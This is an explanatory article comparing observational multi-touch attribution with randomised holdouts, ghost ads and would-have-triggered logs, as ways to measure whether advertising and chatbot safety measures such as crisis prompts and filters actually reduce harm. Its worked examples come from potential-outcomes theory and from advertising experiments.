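# Did a Safety Measure Reduce Harm? Observational Attribution Compared with Randomised Holdouts

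## What it means to say a safety measure reduced harm

Companies that run chatbots and social platforms deploy safety measures, which are changes intended to reduce harm to users or harm that users do to others. Examples include a helpline message, a parental control, a content filter, or a model trained to answer more carefully. Companies usually judge whether a measure works by using their logs, which record what users did and saw. One way to use the logs is attribution, in which an analyst credits an outcome to whatever contacts the log shows before it. The main alternative is a randomised holdout, in which the company withholds the measure from a randomly chosen group and compares that group with everyone else. Advertisers have used both methods for years, sometimes on the same campaign, and the results can differ widely.

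Suppose a chatbot company adds a crisis prompt, a message with a helpline number that appears when a conversation seems to concern suicide. Over the next month, the logged harm rate, which is the share of conversations that the company's own detection system counts as harmful, falls by a fifth. The company concludes that the prompt caused the fall, but that conclusion may be wrong.

If harm falls in the month after a safety measure is introduced, the measure may be the reason, but other things can change in that month too. New users arrive, the school term ends, engineers adjust the model or the detector, and some users learn which words bring up the safety prompt and stop typing them. Several safeguards may also be introduced together. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), for example, OpenAI described a new default model, wider access to crisis hotlines,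 the rerouting of sensitive conversations to safer models, and reminders to take breaks. The company estimated that responses falling short of its own standards in conversations about suicide and self-harm had dropped by 65% as it rolled out the new model and the other safeguards. That estimate covers all the changes together, so nobody could work out from it how much the hotline access contributed.

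The company in the example is making a claim about what would have happened in the same month, with the same users, if there had been no prompt.

### One user, two outcomes

Statisticians define this idea precisely using potential outcomes. Let Y be 1 if a particular user comes to harm in a particular week and 0 if not. The user has two potential outcomes for that week, Y₁ if the prompt appears and Y₀ if it does not. Suppose the prompt appears and the user stays safe, so Y₁ = 0.

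| What the user meets | Outcome that week | Did anyone observe it? |
|---|---|---|
| The crisis prompt | Y₁ = 0 (no harm) | Yes |
| No crisis prompt | Y₀ = 0 or 1 | No, and nobody ever will |

The lower row is the counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the same person without the measure. The effect of the prompt on this user is Y₁ − Y₀. The prompt prevented a harm if Y₀ is 1 and did nothing if Y₀ is 0, but the log looks the same in both cases.

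Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, used the name Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference for the fact that nobody can observe both outcomes on the same unit. Holland also stressed that an effect is always relative to some alternative. This matters for safety measures because "no prompt" could mean that the chatbot answers as it did before, that it refuses to continue, or that it replies warmly and asks a question. A prompt might do better than a refusal and worse than a warm reply, so a claim that it "reduced harm" is incomplete until the company says which alternative it replaced.

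Holland described two ways around the problem. One is to assume that nothing would have changed without the intervention. Someone who flicks a light switch concludes that the switch turned on the light, because the room was dark a moment ago and would have stayed dark. That conclusion would be unjustified if the light had been flickering all evening. The company with the crisis prompt likewise assumes that, without the prompt, the harm rate across millions of people would have stayed the same.

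The other way is to estimate the average effect across people instead of the effect on each individual. The analyst observes Y₁ for some people and Y₀ for others, then compares the two groups. How well this comparison estimates the average effect depends on how people came to be in one group or the other.

### Assigned users and exposed users

A measure's effect can be averaged over everyone eligible for it or only over those exposed to it, meaning the people who actually see or receive the ad or safety measure. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) analysed 663 advertising experiments at Facebook. In the median experiment, 77% of the users eligible for a campaign saw at least one of its ads. The share would be far smaller for a crisis prompt, since OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

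The intention-to-treat effect is the difference in average outcome between everyone assigned to the measure and everyone held out, whether or not they received it. The effect on the exposed is the average of Y₁ − Y₀ among the people who received the measure.

The effect on the exposed and the intention-to-treat effect can differ greatly in size. Suppose a prompt appears to 0.15% of users and lowers their chance of harm by 2 percentage points. The effect on the exposed is −2 points, and the intention-to-treat effect is 0.15% of that, or 3 fewer people harmed per 100,000 users. A clinician who wants to know whether such prompts help people in crisis needs the effect on the exposed, while a company that wants to know how launching the prompt affected its users as a whole needs the intention-to-treat effect.

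Converting between them assumes that assignment has an effect only through exposure, so a user who never sees the prompt is unaffected by it. This is plausible for a prompt but less so for a parental control, since a parent who hears about the control may start paying closer attention without ever switching it on.

Advertisers usually report lift, which is the effect on the people exposed divided by the rate those people would have shown without exposure. Unlike an advertiser measuring sales, a safety team measuring harm hopes for a negative lift. If 10% of the people exposed to a safety measure would have come to harm without it and 8% did with it, the lift is −20%.

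### Where the simple comparison goes wrong

Without a holdout, the obvious thing to do is to compare exposed users with unexposed users. A little algebra shows what that comparison contains. Write E(Y | exposed) for the average outcome among exposed users. Exposed users reveal their Y₁ and unexposed users reveal their Y₀, so the observed difference is

```
E(Y₁ | exposed) − E(Y₀ | unexposed)
```

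Now subtract and add the same quantity, E(Y₀ | exposed), the rate at which the exposed users would have come to harm (or bought the product) without exposure. The total stays the same, and the terms fall into two pairs:

```
  E(Y₁ | exposed) − E(Y₀ | exposed)       effect on the exposed
+ E(Y₀ | exposed) − E(Y₀ | unexposed)     selection bias
```

The difference in average outcomes between exposed and unexposed users equals the effect on the exposed plus selection bias, which is the gap that would exist between the two groups even if exposure did nothing. This identity holds for every ad and every safety measure, no matter how much data is logged.

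*A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2016) provides real numbers for each term. One of its Facebook experiments covered a retailer's two-week campaign and 25.5 million users. Among eligible users, 0.104% of those who saw the ads made a purchase, against 0.020% of those who did not. The paper scales all these rates by a constant to protect the retailer. The experiment's holdout showed that 0.059% of the exposed users would have bought without the ads. Of the 0.084-point difference, the ads therefore account for 0.045 points, and the other 0.039 points are selection bias. The lift measured by the experiment was 77%, with a 95% confidence interval from 37% to 117%, while the simple comparison gave 416%.

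In advertising, selection bias tends to make ads look more effective than they are, because platforms show them to people who were likely to buy anyway. It can easily make a safety measure look less effective than it is. The textbook chapter *Potential Outcomes Causal Model*, from *Causal Inference: The Mixtape*, gives an invented example. A perfect doctor knows how long each of ten cancer patients would live after surgery and after chemotherapy, and gives each patient the better option. The surgery patients live 7 years on average, 4.4 years longer than the 2.6 they would have lived on chemotherapy. But the chemotherapy patients live 7.4 years on average, so comparing the two groups makes surgery appear to shorten life by 0.4 years. The selection bias is 2.6 − 7.4, or −4.8 years, and adding it to the true effect of 4.4 years gives the observed difference of −0.4.

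A crisis prompt that appears only to people in danger has the same problem as the surgery. If the trigger works well, users who see the prompt will come to harm more often than users who do not, and a naive analyst could conclude that the prompt is dangerous. A parental control that careful families choose to switch on is likely to look more effective than it is.

More data alone would not fix this, because the selection term contains E(Y₀ | exposed), an average of outcomes that nobody observed. With ten times as many users, the estimate would be more precise but would still include the selection term.

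### What randomisation does to the bias

In a holdout, the company randomly assigns people to the measure or to a held-out group before anyone encounters it. Because assignment doesn't depend on how a person would fare without the measure, the average Y₀ is the same in both groups, apart from chance, and the selection term for comparing them is zero on average. Random assignment tends to balance characteristics the company never recorded as well as those it did. In the retailer's experiment, the average age was 31.7 in both groups, and the average time since joining Facebook was 2,287 days in one and 2,288 in the other.

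Random assignment determines who can see the measure, but some of those people never see it. Comparing exposed with unexposed users within the assigned group reintroduces selection bias, even in a properly randomised experiment, and this is how the figure of 416% arises. Comparing the whole assigned group with the whole holdout avoids this bias, and dividing the difference by the share exposed gives the effect on those exposed. Even this approach assumes that one person's assignment does not affect other people's outcomes.

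Randomisation can work when harm is rare and the stakes are high, though it may require a very large trial. Causal Inference: The Mixtape recounts the 1954 field trial of the Salk polio vaccine, in which researchers randomly gave about 400,000 children either the vaccine or a placebo. The doctors who diagnosed polio did not know which children had received the vaccine. Polio struck 33 of the 200,745 vaccinated children and 115 of the 201,229 in the placebo group, or about 16 and 57 cases per 100,000. That is a reduction of 71%, and a gap that large would arise by chance about once in a billion trials.

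### Responses, encounters and injuries

The Salk researchers counted cases of polio, but when a company says that harm fell, it is often much less clear what it counted. "Harm" can refer to the system's responses, the harmful material that users saw, or the injury, loss or distress that people suffered.

Most published evidence about chatbots concerns their responses. This includes OpenAI's 65% figure and the company's tests on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, in which automated graders scored the new model as 91% compliant with the desired behaviour, up from 77% for its predecessor. Such evidence can be quite strong as a measure of responses, because engineers can get close to observing the counterfactual by giving the same conversation to both models and comparing the replies, although they cannot replay a person's week with each model to compare the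 effects on that person.

Outside testers also mostly examine chatbots' responses. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to refer users to resources. For its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026), Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched a teen version of ChatGPT. Its testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and the parent received no alert.

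A failure like this is stronger evidence about harm than a success would be, because an alert that never arrives cannot help anybody. One that does arrive may lead to a useful conversation or an angry one, or the parent may dismiss it. Similarly, a chatbot can recommend a helpline every time it should to people who never call it.

Counting encounters with harmful material comes closer to measuring harm to people, but the result can depend on whether the count is of views or of people. A filter might halve views of graphic posts without changing the number of people who see at least one, if most of the views came from a small group. And a user who cannot find the material on one platform may find it on another.

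Injury, loss and distress mostly happen outside the product. Messages about suicide give some indication of distress, but only while people keep writing them. If users found the crisis prompt irritating and stopped mentioning suicide to the chatbot, the logged harm rate would fall even though their distress had not changed.

### Why compare with advertising

Advertising has many cases in which a randomised experiment has measured the effect, while safety research has few. The 663 Facebook experiments contain about 7.9 billion observations, each one a user in an experiment, and the median experiment held out 10% of its users. An analyst can ignore the holdout, estimate the effect from the logs of everyone else, and then check the estimate against the experimental result. Repeating this across hundreds of experiments tests how reliable the log-based method is.

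The reasons that exposure to ads is non-random also apply fairly well to safety measures. Gordon and colleagues (2016) list three. Advertisers bid more for people who are likely to buy, delivery algorithms increasingly target the kinds of people who respond as the campaign runs, and people have to be online to see an ad, which also makes an online purchase more likely. Similarly, safety rules target risky users, engineers keep refining the classifiers, and someone who talks to a chatbot for hours a day has more chances to trigger a safety prompt and more chances for something to go wrong.

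The comparison is weaker for outcomes. Sales are common, and the seller wants to record every one. Code on the order confirmation page reports each purchase to the platform, and Gordon and colleagues could restrict their 2022 study to outcomes with at least 5,000 recorded events among the users assigned to see ads. Serious harms are much rarer, and nothing similar reports them automatically. OpenAI compares its own detection problem to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Writing about later work on conversations involving self-harm or harm to others, OpenAI still called it a "difficult, long-term challenge" to recognise risk that becomes clear only over time. Withholding a safety measure can also hurt the people held out. A held-out user in a suicidal crisis may miss a helpline number, whereas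 a held-out Facebook user sees the ad that came second in the auction and is no worse off.

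## How multi-touch attribution divides credit

Attribution starts from a recorded sale and works backwards to the ads that reached the buyer. *Amazon Ads Multi-Touch Attribution* (Lewis, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2025) points out that a randomised experiment works in the opposite direction, since the experimenter first decides who can see the ad and then counts the purchases in each group. Attribution is "multi-touch" when several contacts can share the credit for one purchase.

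### Paths in, shares out

Multi-touch attribution starts with a set of paths. Each path lists one person's contacts with an advertiser in time order and ends with or without a purchase. Anderl, in a doctoral dissertation on online marketing, built such paths for four online sellers of travel, clothes and luggage. Each contact was a visit to the seller's website, labelled with its origin, such as a search ad, a newsletter or an address typed into the browser. Between 0.9% and 2.0% of the paths ended in a purchase. Most were short, and at one of the clothes sellers 86% contained a single contact. The paths were based on browser cookies, so someone who clicked an ad on a phone and then bought on a laptop would count as two people.

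Multi-touch attribution gives each contact a share of the credit, and the analyst adds up these shares by channel. A channel is a route for reaching people, such as email, search ads or a particular ad network.

In an invented example, a shop advertises through two channels. It shows display banners to a broad audience and retargeting banners to people who have already visited its website. The log covers 1,000 people and 40 purchases.

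| Path | People | Purchases | Purchase rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display only | 600 | 6 | 1% |
| Retargeting only | 200 | 10 | 5% |
| Display, then retargeting | 200 | 24 | 12% |

How many of the 40 purchases belong to display?

### Four answers from one log

Last-touch attribution gives all the credit to the final contact before the purchase. Display gets credit for the 6 purchases from people who saw only display ads, and retargeting gets credit for the other 34.

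Linear attribution splits each purchase equally among the contacts on its path. Each channel now gets credit for 12 of the 24 purchases on the mixed path, so display has 18 and retargeting has 22. Some advertisers give later contacts more weight, but somebody has to choose how much more, and nothing in the log shows which choice is right.

Markov attribution, which Anderl adapted from earlier work on search advertising, treats the paths as a chain of steps, each with a probability. From each channel, a person moves to another channel, buys, or leaves without buying. The analyst estimates each probability by counting. For example, of the 800 people who saw a display ad, 6 bought next and 200 went on to see a retargeting ad.

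```
start → display          800/1,000 = 0.80
start → retargeting      200/1,000 = 0.20
display → purchase         6/800   = 0.0075
display → retargeting    200/800   = 0.25
retargeting → purchase    34/400   = 0.085

P(purchase) = 0.80 × (0.0075 + 0.25 × 0.085) + 0.20 × 0.085 = 0.040
```

The analyst then deletes one channel, and everyone who would have reached it goes to the exit instead. The resulting drop in the probability of a purchase is that channel's removal effect.

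```
without display:      0.20 × 0.085  = 0.017   removal effect 0.023
without retargeting:  0.80 × 0.0075 = 0.006   removal effect 0.034
```

The two effects add up to 0.057, more than the 0.040 available, because removing either channel can eliminate a purchase on the mixed path. The analyst therefore rescales the effects to percentages. Display gets 40% of the credit, or 16.1 purchases, and retargeting gets 23.9.

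This simple chain uses only the latest contact, so it applies one purchase rate of 8.5% to everybody who reaches a retargeting ad, although the real rates were 5% for people who had not seen a display ad and 12% for people who had. Anderl also tried chains that use up to the last four contacts. These chains predicted purchases considerably better, and Anderl recommended using the last two or three contacts.

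The fourth rule, the Shapley value, comes from the theory of cooperative games, where it divides the winnings of a team among its members. Let v(S) be the purchase rate among people whose contacts came from exactly the set of channels S. If a person met n channels, the credit for channel k is

```
Σ  [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with k added) − v(S) ]
```

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves k out, and |S| is the number of channels in S. In words, the analyst imagines the channels joining in every possible order, notes how much the purchase rate rises when k joins, and averages the rises. With two channels there are only two orders. For the people who saw both ads:

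```
display:      ½ × [ (1% − 0%) + (12% − 5%) ] = 4%
retargeting:  ½ × [ (5% − 0%) + (12% − 1%) ] = 8%
```

For 200 people, those rates give 8 purchases for display and 16 for retargeting. Adding the single-channel paths brings the totals to 14 and 26.

| Rule | Display | Retargeting | Display's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-touch | 6 | 34 | 15% |
| Linear | 18 | 22 | 45% |
| Markov | 16.1 | 23.9 | 40% |
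| Shapley | 14 | 26 | 35% |

Display's share triples between last-touch and linear attribution, and not one customer has behaved differently.

### Why the industry moved past last-touch

An ad network can easily exploit last-touch attribution by buying huge numbers of cheap, barely visible ads in the hope that one of them is the last ad shown to each buyer. *Data-driven multi-touch attribution models* (Shao and Li, 2011) proposed two statistical models to address this. The ad company Turn described both in a patent application, *Method and Apparatus for Data-Driven Multi-Touch Attribution Determination in Multichannel Advertising Campaigns*, and applied them to a software company's campaign with 72.5 million users and 39 channels. One ad network's credited purchases fell from 8,148 under last-touch to 5,567, while another's rose from 470 to 2,037. Turn suspected networks like the first of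 flooding users with cheap ads.

Turn judged its models by how accurately they distinguished buyers from non-buyers and by how little each channel's credit varied between random samples. A model can do well on both tests and still credit ads with sales they did not cause. In ClickZ's *The Math Behind Multi-Touch Attribution*, Shao explained that the final step rescales the credit for each purchase to add up to 100%.

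Dalessandro, Stitelman and colleagues (2012), in *Causally Motivated Attribution for Online Advertising*, brought in the Shapley value a year later. They showed that the simpler of Shao and Li's models gives the same percentages as the Shapley value if a third ad and any after it add nothing. They chose the Shapley value because of incentives. If two channels sell nothing alone but a lot together, and one always comes second, assigning credit by the actual order gives the second channel everything. The first then has no reason to join the next campaign, and the sales disappear. The Shapley value splits the joint gain equally.

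They also simulated 50 million users and 14 channels. One channel showed ads to a quarter of all users and had almost no effect. Last-touch credited it with 4,406 purchases, while the Shapley method credited it with 409, which is a real improvement. But simulated users who saw no ads never bought anything, so the simulation could not test how the method handles purchases that would have happened without ads.

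In *Beyond the Last Touch*, Berman (2018) still called last-touch attribution the most common method, and showed with a game-theoretic model that it encourages too many ads and often lowers advertisers' profits. Amazon's 2025 system still uses last-touch credit, but combines it with machine-learned credit and weights them by how well they predict the results of randomised experiments.

### The purchases that would have happened anyway

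Suppose two shops both have the log shown above. At the first, none of the 40 buyers would have bought without the ads. At the second, all 40 would have, so the ads caused none of the sales. Each of the four rules uses only the log, so it assigns the same credits at both shops, and those credits always add up to 40.

Last-touch and linear attribution only divide up the purchases that were made. The Markov and Shapley calculations both remove a channel, as a counterfactual would, but they rely on assumptions about what people would do without it. The Markov method sends those people to the exit, so someone who had browsed the shop's website and then saw no retargeting ad would have no chance of buying. The Shapley calculation used 0% as the purchase rate without any ads, because the log includes only people who had a contact. Dalessandro and colleagues write that, without an adjustment for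 differences between users, the total being divided is the number of purchases observed and not the lift from the campaign.

An obvious fix is to subtract the purchases that would have happened anyway and divide credit only for the rest. Du, Zhong and colleagues did this at JD.com, a Chinese online retailer with about 300 million users, in *Causally Driven Incremental Multi Touch Attribution Using a Recurrent Neural Network* (2019). They trained a neural network to predict whether a user would buy a brand, given the ads the user had seen, prices and the user's characteristics. For each order, they ran the network once with the brand's ads and once with those ads set to zero. They credited the difference between the two predictions to advertising and divided it among the ads with a Shapley formula.

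Suppose the invented shop's log also covered people who saw no ads, and 0.5% of them bought something. Subtracting that rate from everybody removes 5 purchases and leaves 35 to divide, 10.5 for display and 24.5 for retargeting. But people who get retargeting ads have already been to the website. They might well have bought at a rate of 4% without the ad, in which case 0.5% is too little to subtract. Du and colleagues' network can do better than a flat rate because it predicts a separate rate for each user, but it learns from users who were not randomly assigned to ads. Du and colleagues list this as a limitation and hope that a rich set of user characteristics will reduce the problem, "albeit not perfectly".

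### When the credit has a causal reading

There is a condition under which a model like this would measure causes: the log must contain every factor that affects both who sees the ad and who buys. Write W for everything the log records about a user before the ad. The condition then says that, among users with the same W, those who saw the ad and those who did not would have bought at the same rate without it:

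```
E(Y₀ | exposed, W) = E(Y₀ | unexposed, W)
```

This makes the selection bias zero within each group of similar users, but one unrecorded cause of both seeing ads and buying is enough to bring the bias back. For example, someone whose phone has just broken will read phone reviews, be shown phone ads and buy a phone, but the log doesn't record that the old phone broke.

Dalessandro and colleagues also require that the ad come before the purchase and that every kind of user have some chance of seeing it. The comparison also needs some users of each kind who missed the ad. If a shop retargets every visitor to its website, there are no similar visitors left to compare them with. Dalessandro and colleagues thought it highly likely that real multichannel campaigns would violate the requirements about both unrecorded causes and the chance of exposure, because each ad company picks its audience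 with private data that the analyst never sees. In that case, they say, the credit measures a channel's "importance" and not its causal effect.

Good predictions do not show that the condition holds. To predict whether a user bought on a given day, Du and colleagues' network also uses ads the user saw after that day, because people who have just bought a phone stop searching for phones. These later ads improve the predictions, but they cannot have caused the purchase.

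### Can the ranking be right when the totals are wrong?

The best defence of attribution is that an advertiser often needs to know only how its campaigns compare, not how much each one added to sales. Lewis and colleagues describe an advertiser who spends $1,000 on each of two campaigns, where the first adds $2,000 in sales and the second adds $6,000. If a model doubled both sales figures, it would still show that the second campaign worked three times as well, and the advertiser would still spend the next dollar there.

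Attribution also costs little, runs continuously and produces a number for every contact. Lewis and colleagues note that an experiment gives only one estimate for a whole campaign, often with a wide margin of error, and that it cannot make direct use of clicks, because people in the holdout had no ad to click on. Holding out half the audience for every ad would also stop advertisers from reaching many of the people they wanted. JD.com showed about 80 billion ads across more than 200 ad types in a typical 15-day period, and Du and colleagues considered it infeasible to randomise exposure across all of them.

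This defence is fair as long as the model overstates every channel's effect by roughly the same factor. In the invented shop, the Shapley credits are 14 purchases for display and 26 for retargeting. If the two channels cost the same and display really caused half of its 14 purchases, retargeting must have caused more than 7 of its 26, or 27%, to be the better buy. If it caused only 4, display was the better buy and all four rules ranked the channels in the wrong order. An owner who moved money from display to retargeting because of that ranking would lose sales.

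Multi-touch attribution is most likely to credit ads for purchases that would have happened anyway when a shop uses retargeting, because the shop picks people who have already shown an interest. Dalessandro and colleagues looked at four retargeting campaigns and treated an earlier visit to, or purchase from, the advertiser's site as another channel. They assigned that history between 38% and 73% of the credit for conversions (purchases or other actions the advertiser wanted). The study was not an experiment, and the calculation could only account for the one kind of prior interest the company had recorded. Still, the results suggest that a large part of what retargeting appears to achieve comes from the choice of audience.

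The ranking is more believable between contacts that reach similar people, such as two designs of the same banner. It seems to be poor across different campaigns. *Media Measurement and the Assisted Own Goal* (Konitzer, 2026) cites a comparison with 2,226 randomised experiments at Meta in which last-click credit had an R² of 0.19, where 1 would mean that it predicted the experimental results perfectly.

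Konitzer, whose employer sells measurement by experiment, also describes a failure in the opposite direction. Suppose a video platform's ads win 1,000 new buyers, but 300 of them don't trust the platform's checkout and buy on a large marketplace instead. If the marketplace shares no data, the platform's log contains only 700 purchases. Reweighting the visible contacts cannot recover the other 300, and the marketplace may credit those sales to its own ads.

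### Several safeguards, one averted incident

A chatbot company has a similar problem dividing credit when several safeguards act on one conversation. Suppose a user asks for a method of suicide. The model refuses, a filter checks the reply, and a panel with a helpline number appears. The user comes to no harm. The teams responsible for the three safeguards would each like to report this as a success.

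Last-touch attribution gives all the credit to the panel because it appeared last. Linear attribution gives each of the three safeguards a third. The Markov method does the same if every such conversation passes through all three, because removing any one of them would stop every path from reaching the outcome being credited.

Now suppose somebody knew the facts. Either the refusal or the filter alone would have kept the method from the user, this would have prevented the harm, and the panel made no difference. The Shapley value then gives half the credit to the refusal, half to the filter and none to the panel. Yet switching off any single safeguard would have changed nothing, because the refusal and the filter back each other up. A company deciding whether to drop the filter needs to know what the filter adds while the refusal is in place, which here is nothing. A half share of the credit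 would mislead it. (In practice the filter would still earn its keep on the occasions when the model fails to refuse.)

To calculate those Shapley values, the company would need the outcome under all eight combinations of the three safeguards, but its ordinary log contains only the combination with everything switched on. *Fair Effect Attribution in Parallel Online Experiments* (Buchholz, Bellini and colleagues, 2022) uses Shapley values to share out the effects of experiments that run at the same time, and a company that randomised each safeguard separately could do something similar. To study the chatbot's replies rather than what happens to users, engineers could run the same test conversations through all eight combinations.

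A more basic difficulty is that an averted harm, unlike a sale, leaves no record. An analyst in advertising can start with a list of 40 real purchases, whether or not ads caused them. In a safety log, the outcome of an averted harm looks the same as that of a novelist who was only researching a scene, so nobody can identify the averted harms and divide credit for them.

Starting from the harms that did occur doesn't solve this. The helpline panel appears to people at risk, so last-touch attribution would count it as the cause of many of those harms.

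A company can count how often a safeguard acted, for example the number of messages a filter blocked. If it treats each block as an averted incident, the error can be much larger than in advertising. The shop can claim at most 40 purchases, because only 40 took place, but there is no such limit on the number of messages a filter can block. If engineers make the filter so sensitive that it blocks twice as many messages, and all of the extra ones are harmless, the number of "incidents averted" doubles.

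## How a randomised holdout works and how large it must be

A company can estimate how many harms a safety measure averted by withholding it from a random group and counting the harms in both groups, even though nobody can identify the individual averted harms in a safety log. Advertisers do the same with sales and call it a lift test. The calculation is simple, but it is harder to work out who in the holdout would have been exposed to the measure and to find enough people.

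### A lift test in order

Before the campaign starts, the advertiser should define the eligible users, for example all women aged 18 to 54, and decide which outcome to count and for how long. Otherwise, it can later pick whichever group or week made the ad look best.

The platform then assigns each eligible user to a group at random. It can do this with a hash function, a formula that turns a user's ID into a number unrelated to anything about the user. *Counterfactual-based Incrementality Measurement in a Digital Ad-Buying Platform* (Chalasani, Buchalter and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that holds out every ID whose number ends in 0, which is about 10% of users. The same ID always produces the same number, so a user stays in the same group on every visit, but someone with two IDs can end up in both groups. This is less of a problem on Facebook, where people log in on every device,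 than for a chatbot that people can use without an account.

Next, the platform withholds the ad from held-out users. Gordon and colleagues explain that Facebook still runs its usual auction for these users, but shows them the runner-up if the advertiser's ad wins. The algorithm that decides whom to target therefore treats both groups alike. A platform testing a crisis prompt would likewise run the detector on everyone's conversations, but let the chatbot answer held-out users as it did before the launch.

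The platform has to log outcomes the same way in both groups. This is easy for purchases, since the code on the order confirmation page runs whether or not the buyer saw an ad. A safety team could accidentally log outcomes differently by putting a button for reporting self-harm in the crisis prompt. The company would then learn of more self-harm among users who get the prompt, because nobody else has the button.

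Before comparing outcomes, the analyst checks that the groups were alike to begin with. Gordon and colleagues made 1,251 comparisons across 15 Facebook experiments, checking average characteristics of the two groups in each. Chance alone should make about 5% of such differences statistically significant at the 5% level, and 4% were.

### One campaign, three answers

Suppose an advertiser runs a test with a million users in each group.

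| Group | Users | Purchases | Purchase rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holdout | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1.00% |
| Test group, everyone | 1,000,000 | 10,500 | 1.05% |
| Test group, saw the ad | 770,000 | 9,240 | 1.20% |
| Test group, did not see the ad | 230,000 | 1,260 | 0.55% |

Ignoring the holdout and comparing exposed with unexposed users in the test group gives a lift of 119%, most of which is selection bias.

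A more careful analyst might compare the exposed users with the holdout, 1.20% against 1.00%, and report a lift of 20%. This isn't a proper experiment, because although random assignment made the two groups of a million alike, the analyst has since removed from the test group 230,000 people who rarely buy and left their counterparts in the holdout.

The comparison should also leave out the roughly 230,000 people in the holdout who would have missed the ad. Nobody knows who they are, but they resemble the 230,000 people in the test group who missed it. Because neither set saw the ad, they should also have made about 1,260 purchases. Subtracting these leaves 8,740 purchases by the other 770,000 people in the holdout, a rate of 1.135%. The exposed users made 9,240 purchases, which is 500 more, so the lift is 500/8,740, or about 5.7%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2.5% to 9%.

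### Dividing by the share exposed

The same reasoning gives a general formula. Let s be the share of the test group that was exposed. The intention-to-treat effect is an average over the exposed and the unexposed:

```
intention-to-treat effect =      s    × (effect on the exposed)
                            + (1 − s) × (effect of assignment on the unexposed)
```

If assignment does nothing to people who never see the ad, the second line is zero, and

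```
effect on the exposed = intention-to-treat effect / s
                      = 0.05 points / 0.77
                      = 0.065 points

lift = 0.065 / (1.20 − 0.065) = 5.7%
```

The correction requires that assignment is random, that it affects outcomes only through exposure, that users do not affect one another, and that nobody in the holdout gets the ad. Exposure does not have to be random, so the platform can use any rule to decide who sees the ad, as long as it would have applied the same rule to the holdout.

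This problem is called non-compliance, a term from drug trials in which some patients do not take the drug. It can also occur in the holdout. If 5% of held-out users got the measure another way, the analyst would divide by 72 percentage points, the difference in exposure between the groups, instead of 77. The result would then apply only to people whose exposure depended on their assignment, and the calculation would assume that being assigned to the measure never made anyone less likely to get it.

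Chalasani and colleagues needed the correction because of a bias peculiar to auctions. They worked on MediaMath, a system that bids for ad slots on behalf of advertisers. MediaMath assigned people to the test or holdout group before bidding, and bid only for the test group. If it had assigned them after winning an auction, the advertiser would have paid for slots it could not use, wasting 10% of its budget with a 10% holdout. But some of the bids for the test group lost, often because a rival bidder thought the person was a better prospect. The people who saw the ad could therefore be less likely to buy than the people who didn't, and comparing them with the whole holdout could give a negative lift for an ad that works. They call this "win bias". Their correction divides by the share of test users for whom the bid won.

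They also report that most earlier measurements by MediaMath's clients and partners had found no lift or negative lift, and they attribute these results to errors of this kind. They may be right, but MediaMath made its money by buying ads, and some of the ads measured may not have worked.

### Finding the counterparts in the holdout

Dividing by the share exposed gives the right answer on average, but the estimate is less precise than it could be. In the example, 230,000 people in each group never had a chance to see the ad, so their purchases add random variation but no information about its effect. Identifying the other 770,000 people in the holdout and comparing only them with the exposed users would remove this variation.

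Advertisers first did this with placebo ads. Whenever a held-out user was due to see the campaign, the platform showed a charity's ad instead and recorded it. Advertisers had to pay for the charity's slots, which discouraged testing. The method then stopped working when platforms began using clicks to decide who saw each ad. *Ghost Ads* (Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer, 2016) gives the hypothetical example of a shoe company whose placebo is an appeal for sea turtles. Different people click on the two ads, so the algorithm soon shows the shoe ad to people who follow fashion and the turtle ad to people who like nature. Comparing the two audiences then reveals little about the effect of the shoe ad.

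A placebo ad also gives the wrong counterfactual. If the shoe company stopped advertising, its competitors might take some of the slots and win customers. Comparing the shoe ad with an ad about turtles doesn't measure how much business the company would lose that way.

When a held-out user visits a page, the platform works out whether the shoe ad would have won the slot. If so, it records that as a "ghost ad" and shows whatever would have appeared without the campaign, at no cost to the advertiser. The analyst then compares people who saw the shoe ad with people who have a ghost ad on record.

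Google could not always tell which ads would have appeared, because a website can reject an ad after Google has chosen it. Johnson and colleagues therefore used predicted ghost ads. Google ran a simulated auction for each user before checking which group the user was in, and logged every predicted win. The analyst then compares the predicted users in the test group with those in the control group, and divides the difference by the share of predicted users in the test group who saw the ad. Comparing people who saw the ad with people predicted to see it would reintroduce selection bias.

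They tested this method on an online sports retailer's retargeting campaign. Almost all (99.9%) of the test users predicted to see an ad did see one. The ads raised the number of purchases by 12.0% and the value of sales by 10.8%. So retargeting can cause sales, even though attribution tends to credit it with many sales it did not cause. The two-week campaign cost $30,500, and placebo ads would have added 43% to that.

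The two groups match only up to each person's first predicted ad. After that, the ads change what people do. Some buy, and the retailer stops advertising to them, while ghost ads keep being recorded for similar people in the holdout. A sound comparison therefore includes everyone with at least one predicted ad and follows them from the first, rather than comparing users who have the same number of ads on record.

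### The would-have-triggered log

The ghost ads method can also be used for a triggered safety measure. The company runs its risk detector on conversations in both groups and records each time it flags a conversation for the crisis prompt. The software looks up the user's group only after making this record, and shows the prompt if the user is not held out. The holdout's records are called the would-have-triggered log. The analyst compares everyone who triggered the detector in one group with everyone who triggered it in the other.

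*Zero to Hero* (2021) shows that this comparison estimates the same quantity as dividing the intention-to-treat effect by the share who triggered. Both methods assume that the measure has no effect on people who never trigger it, but the estimate that uses the log is more precise.

It also requires that whether someone triggers does not depend on anybody's assignment, a condition that *Network experimentation at scale* (2020) states formally. With a crisis prompt, this is reasonable for the first trigger, since the two groups have had the same experience until then, but not for later triggers, since people may learn to avoid the words that set the prompt off. As with ghost ads, the analyst should select people by their first trigger and follow all of them afterwards.

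How long to follow users is a separate choice. The method in *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (2018) counts everything a user does after first triggering, including on days when the user doesn't trigger again. This suits a crisis prompt, because someone might save the helpline number on Monday and call it on Friday.

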